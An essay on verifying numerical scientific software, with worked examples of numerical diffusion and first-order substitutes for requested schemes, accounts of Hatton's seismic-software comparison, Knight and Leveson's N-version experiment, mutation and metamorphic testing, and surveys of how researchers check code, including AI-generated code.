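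Refining the grid further usually distinguishes these cases. If the grids are merely too coarse, the estimate climbs towards the expected order as the cells shrink, whereas a substitute's estimate settles at its own, lower order. In large simulations, though, halving the cells again may take more computing time than the project has, and the estimates can be very noisy. In one turbulent flow used as an illustration in the Journal of Fluids Engineering's *Editorial Policy Statement on the Control of Numerical Accuracy* and its accompanying procedure, the estimated order varied from 0.012 to 8.47 between points on a single line, with an average of 1.49. Under the procedure, a match with the expected order is good evidence that the grids are fine enough, but a mismatch doesn't necessarily mean the calculation is unsatisfactory.

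### A pulse carried along by the upwind scheme

The second example uses the same river without mixing. A pulse of pollutant moves downstream at a constant speed *a* and should keep its shape exactly. The speed is *a* = 1, the cells have width Δ*x* = 0.01, and the pulse is bell-shaped with a standard deviation of 0.05, or five cells. The program runs until *t* = 1, when the pulse should have moved a distance of 1, or 100 cells.

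Let *C* be the fraction of a cell that the water crosses in one time step, here 0.5. (This is the Courant number.) The first-order upwind scheme calculates each new concentration from the cell itself and its upstream neighbour:

new value = (1 − *C*) × own value + *C* × upstream value.

With *C* = 0.5, the new value is the average of the cell's old value and its upstream neighbour's. This makes physical sense, because half of the water in the cell has just arrived from upstream. But the scheme then spreads the incoming pollutant evenly over the whole cell, so some of the pollutant gets ahead of where it should be and some falls behind.

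*Probabilistic analysis of the upwind scheme for transport* (Delarue and Lagoutière, 2007) explains the resulting error by treating the two weights as probabilities and following a random path backwards from a cell to the starting data. The same idea is easier to picture forwards, with many small parcels of pollutant that each move one cell downstream with probability *C* at every step and otherwise stay put. The upwind scheme calculates the average outcome. After *n* steps a parcel has moved *nC* cells on average, which is exactly the right distance, but the parcels scatter around this average with a variance of *nC*(1 − *C*) cells squared.

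In units of distance, the variance is *at*Δ*x*(1 − *C*). Ordinary diffusion with a coefficient *D* adds a variance of 2*Dt*, so the scheme behaves as if the river had an extra mixing coefficient of

*D* = (*a*Δ*x*/2)(1 − *C*).

This is numerical diffusion. It can also be derived by modified equation analysis, which *On numerical broadening of particle size spectra* (2020) credits to a 1968 paper by Hirt. The analyst replaces each term of the scheme with its Taylor series, then uses the original equation to eliminate the higher time derivatives. The result is the equation that the scheme actually approximates. For the upwind scheme, this is the transport equation plus a diffusion term with the coefficient above. The 2020 paper applies the analysis to particles growing by condensation, where the false diffusion makes the calculated range of sizes too broad.

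With the numbers chosen here, *D* = 0.005 × 0.5 = 0.0025. By *t* = 1 the scheme has added a variance of 0.005 to the pulse's original 0.0025, which triples it. The standard deviation is therefore √3 times as large, 0.087 instead of 0.05, and since the total amount of pollutant doesn't change, the peak falls to 1/√3, or 58%, of its original height. The hydrologist sees a smooth, symmetrical hump in the right place, and she has probably seen many real spills spread out this way.

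Refinement exposes the substitution, but she has to do it carefully. If she halves the cells and the time step together, so that *C* stays at 0.5, the peak rises from 58% to 71% and then to 82% of its original height. These figures give an estimated order of 0.25, because a five-cell pulse is far outside the asymptotic range. If she measures the variance of the pulse instead of its height, she gets 0.0075, 0.005 and 0.00375, and the estimated order is already exactly 1 on the same three grids. Both estimates rule out a correctly working second-order scheme, but only the second shows that the scheme is first-order.

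Halving the time step alone would mislead her. The formula for *D* contains the factor 1 − *C*, so a shorter time step makes the false diffusion worse. With each halving, the peak falls from 58% to 50%, then to 47%, and approaches 45%. The changes get smaller each time, so the result would pass a check that it has settled down, but it converges to a wrong answer because the cells are as wide as before.

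The order of accuracy also depends on the starting data. Delarue and Lagoutière note that the upwind scheme is only of order one half for data with sharp edges, such as a spill with a clear boundary, so halving the cell width reduces the total error by a factor of about 1.4. Second-order schemes also lose accuracy at sharp edges. A test of order therefore works best on smooth data, even if the real problem isn't smooth.

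In *Measuring the Numerical Viscosity in Simulations of Protoplanetary Disks in Cartesian Grids* (2023), astrophysicists used the scaling of false diffusion to check a code that simulates the discs of gas in which planets form. False diffusion should be proportional to the cell width for a first-order method and to its square for a second-order one. The measurements ruled out first-order scaling and fitted second-order scaling better, which agrees with the second-order schemes the researchers had selected.

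### Why the better method can have the worse plot

Suppose the hydrologist had asked for the Lax–Wendroff scheme, a standard second-order method that uses the cell and both its neighbours. With *C* = 0.5, the new value is 3/8 of the upstream value plus 3/4 of the cell's own value minus 1/8 of the downstream value. On the same grid, the scheme keeps the peak at 96% of its original height. But the concentration behind the pulse dips below zero, to about −3% of the original peak, and much fainter ripples follow. The peak arrives slightly late, at 0.988 instead of 1.

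*Stochastic modified equations and adaptive stochastic gradient algorithms* (2015), a machine-learning paper whose appendix reviews the classical theory, compares the errors of the upwind and Lax–Wendroff schemes. The upwind scheme's leading error term is a second derivative, which spreads a pulse. Lax–Wendroff's is a third derivative multiplied by Δ*x*², which makes short waves travel at the wrong speed, so they trail behind the pulse as ripples. *A Primer on Eulerian Computational Fluid Dynamics for Astrophysics* reports the same contrast in a shock-wave test, where the upwind scheme created no spurious oscillations but was highly diffusive.

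A better linear scheme wouldn't remove the problem. Sergei Godunov proved in his doctoral work at Moscow State University in the 1950s that a linear scheme that never creates new peaks or dips can be at most first-order accurate. (A scheme is linear if it always combines the old values with the same weights, whatever the data.)

The picture of parcels shows why for a pulse moving at constant speed. A scheme with no negative weights only averages old values, so it can't create a new dip, and its weights work as probabilities. To be second-order accurate, the scheme must move the parcels *C* cells on average without scattering them, since the true pulse doesn't spread. But a parcel can only move a whole number of cells. If the average is half a cell, some parcels must move and others stay, so they scatter. Lax–Wendroff removes the scatter by using a negative weight, the −1/8, which can produce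 a negative concentration. Many modern programs avoid this trade-off with non-linear schemes, which change their weights near steep edges.

As with the ripples of Crank–Nicolson, a tester who relies on appearance will tend to prefer the substitute. *High performance computing and numerical modelling* (2014), a set of lecture notes, shows that the most obvious discretisation of the transport equation produces strong oscillations next to a step, which eventually make the solution worthless. Upwind differencing removes them because its false diffusion keeps the calculation stable. A programmer whose first attempt produced oscillations could switch schemes, see them disappear, and believe that they had fixed a bug.

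The two tables below set the checks against each method.

| Check on logistic growth | Runge–Kutta (requested) | Euler (substitute) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| S-shaped, rising, levels off at 1 | passes | passes |
| Restart from *t* = 1 gives the same value at *t* = 2 | passes | passes |
| Slope from a point and the next one obeys the equation | fails (13% off) | passes exactly |
| Slope from the points on either side obeys the equation | passes (0.3% off) | fails (12% off) |
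| Running backwards returns to 0.1 | passes (0.10001) | fails (0.056) |
| Order estimated from three step sizes is near 4 | passes (3.7) | fails (0.9) |

| Check on the pulse | Lax–Wendroff (requested) | Upwind (substitute) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total pollutant stays the same | passes | passes |
| No negative concentrations | fails (−3% of the original peak) | passes |
| Peak arrives at distance 1 | slightly late (0.988) | passes |
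| Standard deviation stays at 0.05 | passes | fails (0.087) |
| Peak keeps its height | nearly (96%) | fails (58%) |
| Pulse sent out and then back by reversing the flow keeps its height | nearly (96%) | fails (45%) |
| Halving cells and time steps barely changes the peak | passes (96% to over 99%) | fails (58% to 71%) |

The last two checks on the pulse don't require a known answer, but the hydrologist can run the out-and-back test only with mixing switched off, because real mixing cannot be reversed.

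### Which answers survive the substitution

Whether the substitution does any harm depends on what the researcher wants from the program. A biologist who only wants to know where the population levels off will get the right answer from Euler's method. If she wants to know when it reaches half its limit, her answer will be about 12% too late.

The harm is greater if she doesn't know the growth rate and estimates it by fitting the program to measurements. While the population is small, the exact solution grows by a factor of e^0.5 ≈ 1.65 in each step of 0.5, whereas Euler's method with a growth rate *r* multiplies it by 1 + 0.5*r*. To match the data, *r* has to be 1.30 instead of 1. The fitted curve would then follow the early measurements very well, and she would publish a growth rate that is 30% too high, with more confidence because the fit was good.

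For the pulse, the upwind scheme gives the right total amount, the right arrival time for the peak and the right total exposure at any point the whole pulse has passed. But the computed pulse is too low and too wide, which can cause errors in either direction. Suppose a waterworks has to close its intake whenever the concentration exceeds 70% of the original peak. The true pulse stays above that limit for 0.084 time units, but the upwind pulse never reaches it, so a waterworks relying on the program would leave the intake open. If the limit is 20% of the original peak, the true pulse exceeds it for 0.18 time units and the upwind pulse for 0.25, so the intake would stay closed too long.

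The false diffusion also matters less when there is more real mixing. If the river's own mixing coefficient is 0.05, the scheme's extra 0.0025 lowers the peak at *t* = 1 by only about 2%, which is probably less than the uncertainty in the measured coefficient. If the river's coefficient is 0.0025, the scheme doubles the mixing and the peak is 23% too low. The editorial policy of the Journal of Fluids Engineering makes a similar distinction. It requires methods that are at least second-order accurate in space and describes the effect of numerical diffusion in first-order methods as "devastating". Schemes that switch between first and second order count as first-order unless authors can show that the numerical diffusion doesn't swamp the physical diffusion in their model.

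The *Editorial Policy Statement on Numerical and Experimental Accuracy* for the journals of the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics (AIAA) also calls for second-order accuracy in space when the solution is smooth, but it accepts first-order methods for solutions with shock waves. Both policies require authors to state the order of their method, so a reader can compare it with the order found in a refinement study. An author who doesn't know that the program uses a different scheme from the one intended will state the wrong order, and readers can't detect the error from a plot of results on a single grid.

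## Experiments on scientific programs and their checks

In the logistic and river examples, an exact solution gave the size of every error. Researchers studying working scientific software rarely have one. Some have compared independently written programs, and others have inserted faults and counted how many their checks detected. The experiments below all used code written by people.

### Nine packages and one seismic survey

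Companies that search for oil and gas record echoes from rock layers underground. Noise in the recordings is usually at least as strong as the signal, so software puts them through about 30 mathematical steps, each using the output of the previous one, before a geoscientist looks at the resulting picture. Because the companies compete, they keep their code secret, and each has written its own programs for the same published algorithms.

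*The T-Experiments* (Hatton, 1997) describes how Hatton and Andy Roberts compared the existing, competing software packages of nine companies. Each company processed the same marine survey with its own package of roughly 750,000 lines, of which the experiment exercised about 150,000. A 46-page document fixed the order of the steps and every setting, and the researchers checked that the companies had followed it. The main sequence had 14 steps with published algorithms, and the researchers compared the packages' data after each one.

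The first step only reads the tape and converts the number format, so the researchers could use it to test their own comparison software. At this step the packages agreed to about 0.001%, the limit of the arithmetic's precision, except for subtle errors in two packages that the developers later confirmed. Agreement got much worse after that. The percentages below are normalised averages of the absolute differences between packages. On this kind of data, a difference of about 5% is just visible.

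| Point in the processing | Typical disagreement |
| --- | --- |
| After reading the tape | 0.001% |
| Fourth comparison point | about 8% |
| Sixth to tenth points, with heavy computation | about 30% to 100% |
| After a step that compresses the data | about 20% |
| Final point, where the geoscientist looks | about 100% |

These figures exclude errors that shifted traces by one or two time samples, which are typical of a program that starts counting at the wrong place in a list. Hatton found such shifts throughout the data and corrected for them before calculating the differences. The original report of the study, *How Accurate Is Scientific Software?* (Hatton and Roberts, 1994), estimated that disagreement grew by about 1% for every 4,000 lines of code.

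The nine final pictures differed plainly when laid side by side, but each was a legitimate view of the rock by itself, so nobody could have seen the disagreement from one package. Experienced geoscientists at companies outside the study confirmed that the differences could change conclusions about where the oil was. As an example of the cost, Hatton gives a 20-million-dollar well in the wrong place.

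The comparison doesn't show which package was right, if any was. Different packages were furthest from the rest at different steps, and the results fell into clusters, so a majority vote would have been a poor guide. The disagreement also followed the underlying data instead of scattering randomly, which makes it harder to distinguish from real geology.

Hatton blames faults in the code. When one company's package runs on different machines, the results agree to about four significant figures, compared with about one between companies, so hardware and compilers can't explain much of the disagreement between companies. His best evidence is several cases in which the researchers reported a discrepancy to the developers, who each time found a fault that had been in the package for a while. Correcting the fault removed the discrepancy. This shows that faults caused some of the disagreement, but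 not how much, because two programmers can also turn one published formula into slightly different arithmetic without either making a mistake. In another 20 steps with proprietary algorithms, where the companies had more freedom, the disagreement was two to seven times worse.

In a companion experiment, Hatton searched 55 Fortran packages and 68 C packages with automatic tools for misuse of the programming language, such as reading a variable before giving it a value. He estimates about 12 serious faults per 1,000 executable lines in Fortran and 8 in C. He concedes that nobody had measured how closely these faults correspond to wrong results. Such a tool would find nothing wrong with a clean backward Euler program, because choosing the simpler scheme doesn't misuse the language.

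### Independent programs that fail together

Hatton advises scientists to confirm a computed result with at least one independent program, but he warns that two programs can agree and still be wrong. He bases the warning on an experiment on N-version programming, the practice of running several independently written programs in parallel and accepting the majority's answer. The argument for this practice assumes that the programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson reported a test of that assumption in their 1986 paper *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

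Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine wrote 27 programs to one specification. Each program had to decide from simulated radar echoes whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students worked separately and received 15 sample inputs with correct outputs. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to be accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran the programs on a million more random inputs and compared 241 results per input with those of a trusted "gold" program, which had already been through several million tests.

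Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on slightly under 1% of the inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two inputs. Given the programs' individual failure rates, only about 127 shared failures would be expected if they had failed independently. One program from Virginia failed on 323 inputs, and one from Irvine failed on all of the same inputs. If those two had failed independently, they would be expected to share less than one failure.

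Four of the students made the same mistake of comparing the cosines of two angles when the specification required comparing the angles themselves. The two comparisons are mathematically equivalent, but the computer keeps a limited number of digits, and the cosine hardly changes near zero. An angle of half a degree differs from zero by 0.0087 radians, while the cosines differ by only 0.00004. A comparison that keeps four decimal places therefore treats the cosines as equal and the angles as different. Other students checked whether three points lie on a straight line by testing for an angle of 0 degrees and forgot that 180 degrees also counts. The 200 acceptance tests did not detect either mistake. About half of the faults that Knight and Leveson found involved two or more programs.

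Critics at the University of California, Los Angeles, led by Algirdas Avizienis, a prominent proponent of N-version programming, said the students had followed a casual classroom process on a small problem with a specification of only six pages. In the critics' own study, paid two-person teams wrote six programs from a 64-page specification, and only one pair among the 82 faults removed before acceptance was identical.

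Knight and Leveson answered their critics in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, almost five years after first presenting the experiment. They point out that the UCLA group counted identical faults, whereas the assumption of independent failure concerns simultaneous failures, and different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. The UCLA group never tested for independence. A NASA-led team did, using 20 programs written by a method close to the critics' own, and reached the same conclusion as Knight and Leveson. Knight and Leveson also note that their programs failed less often than those in the UCLA studies that published failure rates. This account comes from one side of the dispute, but Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center also judged the assumption "problematic" in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical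 Software Reliability*.

Mark Joseph, a former student of Avizienis, objected that a vote gives a wrong answer only when the failing programs make similar errors. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that produces no usable answer has also failed, which is true of a system that must keep an aircraft flying. The objection has more force for a scientist, such as a hydrologist comparing two programs, because a disagreement warns her of an error. The 1,255 shared failures are therefore an upper limit on how often two of these programs could have agreed on a wrong result.

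Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the one problem they had studied, and their programs were short, at most about 1,000 lines. Still, the mistakes they found came from gaps in knowledge of geometry and numerical analysis, which scientists who write code may share. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that interest in comparing program versions has revived now that AI has made extra versions easy to produce. However, AI models may also share errors.

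The UCLA specification prescribed the algorithms in detail, and Knight and Leveson argue that this made the programs nearly identical in design, so comparing them revealed little. Similarly, if the hydrologist tells two programmers to use Crank–Nicolson, they will probably make more of the same choices and perhaps the same mistakes. But if she leaves the method open, comparing their programs checks only the answer, not whether they implemented a particular method correctly.

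### Inserted faults, tolerances and inputs

Mutation testing doesn't need a second team, because the researcher inserts the faults and knows where they are. Each altered program is called a mutant. In business software, a tester detects a mutant when its output differs from the correct output. This rule doesn't work for numerical code, because even a correct program's output is slightly off. Hook and Kelly (2009), in *Mutation Sensitivity Testing*, therefore measured how the number of detected mutants depends on the tolerance, the largest error a test accepts. They found that a few well-designed tests can detect many faults and that tightening the tolerance often helps more than running extra tests.

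In the master's thesis behind that article, *Using Code Mutation to Study Code Faults in Scientific Software* (2009), Hook made four kinds of changes to eight small numerical routines and ran 1,155 tests. He concluded that a reference value is of questionable use for testing once its uncertainty exceeds about 80% of the expected output. Most substitutes need a much tighter limit.

The logistic equation from the previous section shows why. Two mutants of the Runge–Kutta program that the biologist asked for, with a step of 0.5, each contain one small change. One leaves out a division by two, so the second slope comes from the end of the step instead of the middle. The other counts the two middle slopes once instead of twice. The table compares both with the Euler substitute at *t* = 2, where the exact value is 0.4509.

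| Program | Value at *t* = 2 | Error | Tolerance needed to reject it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Runge–Kutta, correct | 0.4508 | 0.02% | none of practical size |
| Division by two left out | 0.4672 | 3.6% | below 3.6% |
| Euler's method | 0.3918 | 13% | below 13% |
| Middle slopes not doubled | 0.3098 | 31% | below 31% |

A tester with a tolerance of 50% accepts all four programs, and one with a tolerance of 5% accepts the correct program and one mutant. More tests from similar starting values at the same tolerance would mostly give the same results.

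The choice of input matters as much. Suppose the biologist starts the population at its limit, *y* = 1, where she knows it must stay. All the slopes are then zero, so the four programs return exactly 1 at any tolerance. If she starts from an empty flask, the slopes are again zero and the programs return exactly 0. If she starts from 0.1 and runs the calculation for a long time, all four level off at 1. The programs therefore agree in the cases where she is most likely to know the answer.

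Kelly, Gray and Shao, in *Examining random and designed tests to detect code mistakes in scientific software*, repeated Hook's analysis and confirmed his result on tolerances. They say that whether a tester notices a mistake depends on the tolerance, the largest discrepancy the mistake can cause, the structure of the code, and the choice of input. They advise starting with random inputs, then designing tests for the boundaries of the physical problem and of the program's conditional statements. Their definition of a code mistake, "any divergence from what was intended", would include a substituted method, but the mistakes in their experiments were small alterations generated by Hook's software tool.

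Wu and Mitchell, in *Mutant Accuracy Testing for Assessing the Implementation of Numerical Algorithms*, tried to use mutants to judge the program itself instead of its tests. A fourth-order method is accurate because its coefficients make the larger error terms cancel. Almost any change to a coefficient should spoil the cancellation, so mutants of a correct program should be much less accurate than the original. If the original already contains a fault, it has less accuracy to lose, so more of its mutants should be about as accurate as it is.

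They tested the idea on short programs for three fourth-order methods: Simpson's rule for integrals, cubic splines for drawing a smooth curve through points, and Runge–Kutta. They wrote a correct version of each and a total of 40 faulty versions, keeping only faults that still let the answer converge as the step shrank. For every program, they generated mutants and used a statistical test to find which were less accurate than the original.

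Most mutants were indeed worse. A mutant survived if the test did not find it worse. For the correct Simpson program, 5% to 9% of mutants survived, and for the correct spline program fewer than 1% did. These survivors had usually improved the accuracy by shrinking the step. But of nine faulty Simpson programs, three had about the same survival rate as the correct one and two had a lower rate. One of those two used a smaller step than requested, and the other contained an added error that shrinks as fast as the method's own, so measuring the order of accuracy would not have exposed either. Wu and Mitchell concluded that the survival rate can't serve as an automatic test of correctness.

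All of these experiments needed something to measure errors against. Hook and Kelly used the original program, and Wu and Mitchell used problems built around a known solution. Metamorphic testing needs neither. Chen, Feng and Tse applied it to a program for a partial differential equation, and the river's transport equation is also of this type. Their case study demonstrates the technique on one program but doesn't measure how many faults it would find in others.

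For example, a basic program can compute the steady temperature of a metal plate with fixed edge temperatures by setting each inner point of a grid to the average of its four neighbours. If a tester raises every edge by 10 degrees, every inner point should also rise by 10 degrees. A program that mistakenly weights one neighbour by 0.24 instead of 0.25 breaks this relation, and the tester can see that without knowing the correct temperatures. But a correct program on a very coarse grid satisfies the relation exactly, however inaccurate its temperatures are, because its weights still add up to one. To detect that inaccuracy, the tester would have to compare runs on grids of different sizes.

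### When competing codes agree

Materials physicists have run a comparison like Hatton's, with a much better outcome. Density functional theory calculates the properties of a solid from the density of its electrons. Its equations are exact in principle, but every practical calculation uses an approximate formula, called a functional, for part of the electrons' energy. Many groups have written codes for these calculations, and the codes represent the electrons in very different ways. Some treat every electron explicitly, while others save computing time by replacing each atom's inner electrons with a simplified force called a pseudopotential.

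Lejaeghere and co-authors (2016) compared many of these codes on crystals of the pure elements. The groups all used the same functional to calculate how each crystal's energy changes when the crystal is slightly squeezed or stretched. The recent codes agreed closely, but some older approaches did less well. Later verification studies extended the work to compounds and built a shared set of reference results that developers can now use to check a new code or pseudopotential.

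Agreement took a large joint effort. The groups in the materials project had to settle on one functional, one list of crystals and one quantity to compare, and then run their codes with finer numerical settings than researchers normally use. Developers could see how far their results were from everyone else's and work to reduce the difference. Hatton's companies also followed a common document, but they were rivals who kept their code private, and the researchers traced only a few of the differences between their results to their causes.

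Close agreement among these codes is good evidence that they solve the chosen equations correctly, but not that the equations describe the material, since an error in the functional would affect every code in the same way. A code that matches the reference for a simple crystal at fine settings may still give a poor result for a rough surface at coarser settings chosen to save time.

A user can also learn little from the comparison about which method produced a given result. It was meant to show that codes with different internal methods give the same energies, and the more closely they agree, the less anyone can infer about the method from the energy. If a researcher asked for an all-electron calculation and received one with a good pseudopotential, the result would still match the reference. The substitution may do no harm for the energy of a simple crystal. It could matter for properties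 that depend on the inner electrons, because the pseudopotential leaves those electrons out and the comparison did not examine such properties.

### A substituted method in these experiments

None of these researchers measured how often a check detects that someone has quietly used a simpler method than the named one they were asked to use. Their designs still give some idea of what would happen.

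If a company in Hatton's study had used a cruder algorithm for one step, its package would have looked like one more that disagreed with the others. The packages differed by 30% or more, so a 5% error from the cruder algorithm would probably have gone unnoticed. The researchers could have identified the algorithm as the cause only by reporting the difference to the developers and having them read the code, which is also how they traced the ordinary faults. The materials codes now agree so well that a 5% error would stand out, at least for the crystals and energies in the reference set.

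Knight and Leveson deliberately let the students choose their own algorithms, so no method could count as a substitute. Any program whose results matched the gold program's would have passed. The students who compared cosines came closest to a substitution. They replaced one comparison with another that seemed equivalent and was right on nearly all inputs, but it caused each of their four programs to fail on between 71 and 206 inputs out of a million.

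A few substitutions are as small as the edits that mutation tools make. For example, programmers often write Crank–Nicolson with an adjustable weight, set to 1/2, on the rate at the end of the step. Changing the weight to 1 turns the program into backward Euler. A tool that replaces constants, as Hook's does, could make this change by accident. Whether a tester detected the change would depend on the tolerance, as in the decay example.

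Wu and Mitchell's argument suggests another way to recognise a crude method. A first-order substitute doesn't depend on delicate cancellation, so its mutants might do less damage than those of the fourth-order method that the researcher requested. Wu and Mitchell's 40 faulty programs come closest to testing this, since some of the faults could lower the order of accuracy while the answer still converged. The correct and faulty Simpson programs overlapped too much for the signal to be reliable, even when the researchers had both versions. A scientist who receives one program would have nothing to compare its survival rate with.

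## How scientists check their code, and errors that passed for years

The researchers in those experiments had a second program, a set of planted faults or a trusted reference to measure against. Scientists who write code for ordinary research usually have less to measure against, and interviews and surveys show what they rely on.

### What scientists compare their output with

In the 62 studies that Kanewala and Bieman reviewed, scientists compare output with experiments, measurements of natural events, exact formulas, other programs and results on simplified data, and they also use their professional judgement. The review gives a weakness for each. An experiment tests the model and the code together, so a mismatch doesn't show which of them is wrong. People make mistakes when they derive formulas. Simplified data may be too easy to reveal rounding or truncation problems. Experts can misread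 output, have too little data to judge it, or lack objectivity about their own programs. Kanewala and Bieman found no study that measured how well these checks detect subtle faults.

Rebecca Sanders and Diane Kelly interviewed scientists who write or use scientific software. Kanewala and Bieman cite these interviews as evidence that testing is often unsystematic, that scientists tend to treat the code and the model as one thing, and that some don't know they need to verify the code separately or how to do it.

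A hydrologist who thinks of her program as "the river model" will probably lower the mixing coefficient when the computed curve is wider than the measured one. If the extra width comes from the upwind scheme, she gets a good fit with a wrong coefficient, as the biologist did with her growth rate.

Kanewala and Bieman also found that developers tend to test late, and only on the problem they first wrote the code for, so nobody knows how reliable the code is on other problems. Only 12 of the 62 studies described any standard level of testing, such as testing each routine separately (unit testing) or the whole program together (system testing), and eight of those 12 mentioned just one. Climate modellers test whole programs heavily but hardly ever test single routines. When Thomas Clune and a colleague tested single routines in climate code, they found two faults that tests of the whole program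 could not have revealed.

*Testing Research Software* (Eisty, Kanewala and Carver, 2025), a more recent survey, analysed 131 responses from developers of research software. They were recruited mainly through professional groups and probably test more than most. Of the 129 who answered a question about determining the expected output of a test, 75 said they had trouble often or frequently, 54 said rarely, and nobody chose "never". Among the 92 who explained the trouble, the most common answer by far was that they had nothing reliable to compare the output with.

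The lack of an expected output also reduces how much people test. Of 126 respondents, 56 said it limited the number of tests they ran, and 13 said the affected tests never ran. One respondent could usually estimate an answer to within about 20% but no closer. A 20% tolerance would miss the error in the biologist's logistic curve, where Euler's method gave a value 13% too low at *t* = 2. Another respondent compared new output with an earlier version's but found it hard to say whether either was physically correct.

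Seventy-nine respondents had difficulty choosing tolerances. Few described a solution. The most common were "adjust the tolerance" and ad hoc choices, and only three answers mentioned a reference solution. If the developer doesn't know why a test failed, loosening the tolerance until it passes could let a cruder method through.

Of 111 respondents, 74 judged the quality of their tests by measuring statement coverage, the share of a program's lines that the tests run. Statement coverage doesn't show whether a program uses the intended method, because tests can run every line of a backward Euler program that was supposed to use a different method. None of the respondents mentioned metamorphic testing, which Kanewala and Bieman had also found only in research studies and not in everyday practice.

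These figures probably make the field's testing look better than it is. Of the 131 respondents, 82% called themselves research software engineers, whose job is to build such software, and Eisty and colleagues warn that people who answer a survey about testing may already favour it. Even so, 87% had never taken a formal course that covered testing. In a survey reported in *Challenges and Practices in Quantum Software Testing and Debugging* (2025), 23 of 26 quantum software developers used unit tests, but about two-thirds also relied on ad hoc manual checks, including looking at plots.

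Scientists have practical reasons for testing little. Carver, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *A survey of the state of the practice for research software in the United States*, point out that researchers are under pressure to keep up with their own field, have little time to learn software engineering, and get little career benefit from good software. In an earlier survey of testing, Eisty and Carver (2022) called for a change of culture so that research teams value testing.

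### How scientists judge code written by AI

AI tools let scientists produce code faster and with methods they know less well. Gabrielle O'Brien interviewed 14 researchers at one American university for *How Scientists Use Large Language Models to Program* (2025). Most were confident they could spot bad code. Eleven ran it and inspected the output, for example by looking through the values in a table. Four of them could compare the new code with the original, because they had asked the tool to translate or reorganise code that already worked. Only two described explicit testing. One, an engineering professor with 50 years of programming experience, assumed all code, including his own, was wrong until tested.

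Many interviewees were working in a language or library they didn't know well, which was often why they had asked for help. Checking output is easier than checking unfamiliar code, and for some tasks it is enough. Someone who asks for a table in a different layout knows what the new table should contain, whereas the hydrologist didn't know what her curve should look like.

O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty (2026), in *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, studied the same question on a larger scale. In the summer of 2025 they asked researchers to describe one recent task they had used an AI tool for and explain how they decided the result was acceptable. They classified the answers in 506 accounts. The last column of the table below applies each check to the hydrologist's case, in which the program uses backward Euler instead of Crank–Nicolson.

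| What the researcher reported doing | Share of accounts | Would it reveal backward Euler? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ran the code | 52.8% | No, because it runs without errors |
| Inspected output other than plots | 22.5% | Unlikely, because the values have the right size |
| Read the code | 19.4% | Yes, if the reader knows both schemes |
| Inspected a plot | 16.2% | Unlikely |
| Used domain knowledge or intuition | 11.1% | Unlikely |
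| Consulted documentation, publications or reference code | 8.9% | Possibly, if it sets out the scheme |
| Compared with a benchmark result | 7.5% | Depends on the tolerance and the time step |
| Asked the AI tool to explain | 2.8% | Only if the explanation is accurate |
| Ran a test suite | 2.8% | Depends on the tests |
| Asked a colleague | 2.0% | Yes, if the colleague reads the code and knows both schemes |
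| Checked the mathematics by hand | 1.2% | Yes, if they work out one time step |

The least common check in the table would be one of the best here. For the decay problem with a step of 0.1, the hydrologist can work out on a calculator that backward Euler gives 1/1.1 = 0.9091 after one step and the averaging rule gives 0.95/1.05 = 0.9048. She can print the program's first value and see which it matches. She needs to know only the formula she asked for, not the right answer for the whole run.

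O'Brien and colleagues distinguish evidence that comes only from the exchange between researcher and tool, such as running the code, from evidence with some independence, such as a reference program or a hand calculation. The distinction is useful for wrong answers, but code that substitutes a different method for the intended one can pass even an independent benchmark.

Researchers checked more carefully when the task was mathematical. Of the 59 accounts about mathematical or scientific computing, 34 described more than one check, and only seven relied just on running the code. Some researchers compared the result with textbook examples, and one calculated a few electrical currents by hand to see whether they balanced. But another used a function whose mathematics they didn't fully understand and judged it only by whether it returned the expected results. Of the 100 accounts about plots,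 56 described looking at the figure. O'Brien and colleagues point out that looking may be the right check when somebody has only changed the colours.

The researchers also rated, from 1 to 5, how confident they were in their ability to evaluate the output. Their ratings were not reliably associated with which checks they described, or with how many. They were more closely associated with confidence in the tool (a correlation of 0.33) and in their ability to do the task alone (0.30). Trust in the tool may partly replace checking, or the short written accounts may have been too rough a measure, since somebody who writes "I ran it" may also have looked closely at the numbers. O'Brien and colleagues say they can't tell from their data which explanation is right. Experience made little difference to the checks people reported, but those with less than about four years of programming tended to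 trust the tool more than themselves, while those with more experience tended to trust themselves more.

The sample limits how far these results extend. Almost all the respondents worked in the United States, 40.5% were student research assistants, and the response rate is unknown. Each described a single task from memory, so the percentages are lower bounds on what people did. Most used ChatGPT in a browser, and few had tools that could run and repair the code they generated. Respondents to the wider survey from which these accounts come also had limited experience of formal methods. O'Brien, Parker and colleagues (2025) report in *A survey of generative AI adoption and perceived productivity among scientists who program* that particularly few respondents used testing, and that 191 were unfamiliar with all four practices in the survey: version control, testing, code review, and running checks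 automatically after each change.

Surveys describe how scientists check their code, but they can't show which errors get through. Four well-documented cases show some of these errors, and in each the people involved or later investigators published an explanation.

### Protein structures that were mirror images

Geoffrey Chang's group at the Scripps Research Institute in California worked out the shapes of proteins that pump molecules across cell membranes. Crystallographers do this by firing X-rays at a crystal of the protein and measuring the brightness of thousands of scattered beams. The beams come in pairs. In an ordinary crystal, the two beams in each pair are equally bright, so a molecule and its mirror image produce the same pattern. If the crystal contains suitable heavy atoms, the paired beams differ slightly, and the sign of the difference shows which version is the real one.

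The group processed its data with an in-house program that swapped the two beams of each pair. Chang and his co-authors explain in their December 2006 retraction in *Science* that the swap reversed the sign of the differences. Their maps of the protein's electrons were therefore mirror images, and they built their models to fit these maps.

Chang and Christopher Roth published the first model, of a bacterial pump called MsbA, in *Science* in 2001. It attracted wide interest because some related pumps help cancer cells expel drugs. The data had a resolution of 4.5 ångströms, which was too blurred to distinguish a left-handed coil, which proteins almost never form, from a right-handed one.

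The models also passed a numerical check. Crystallographers calculate the X-ray pattern that their model would produce and measure how far it differs from the observed one. Chang's group adjusted several copies of the model at once to fit the data, and acknowledged in its retraction that this procedure gave reasonable values for this difference even though the structures were wrong. The group's later structures seemed to support the earlier ones, but the same program had processed the data for all of them. Their agreement was therefore weaker evidence than it looked, as it was with the student programmers who made the same mistake about angles.

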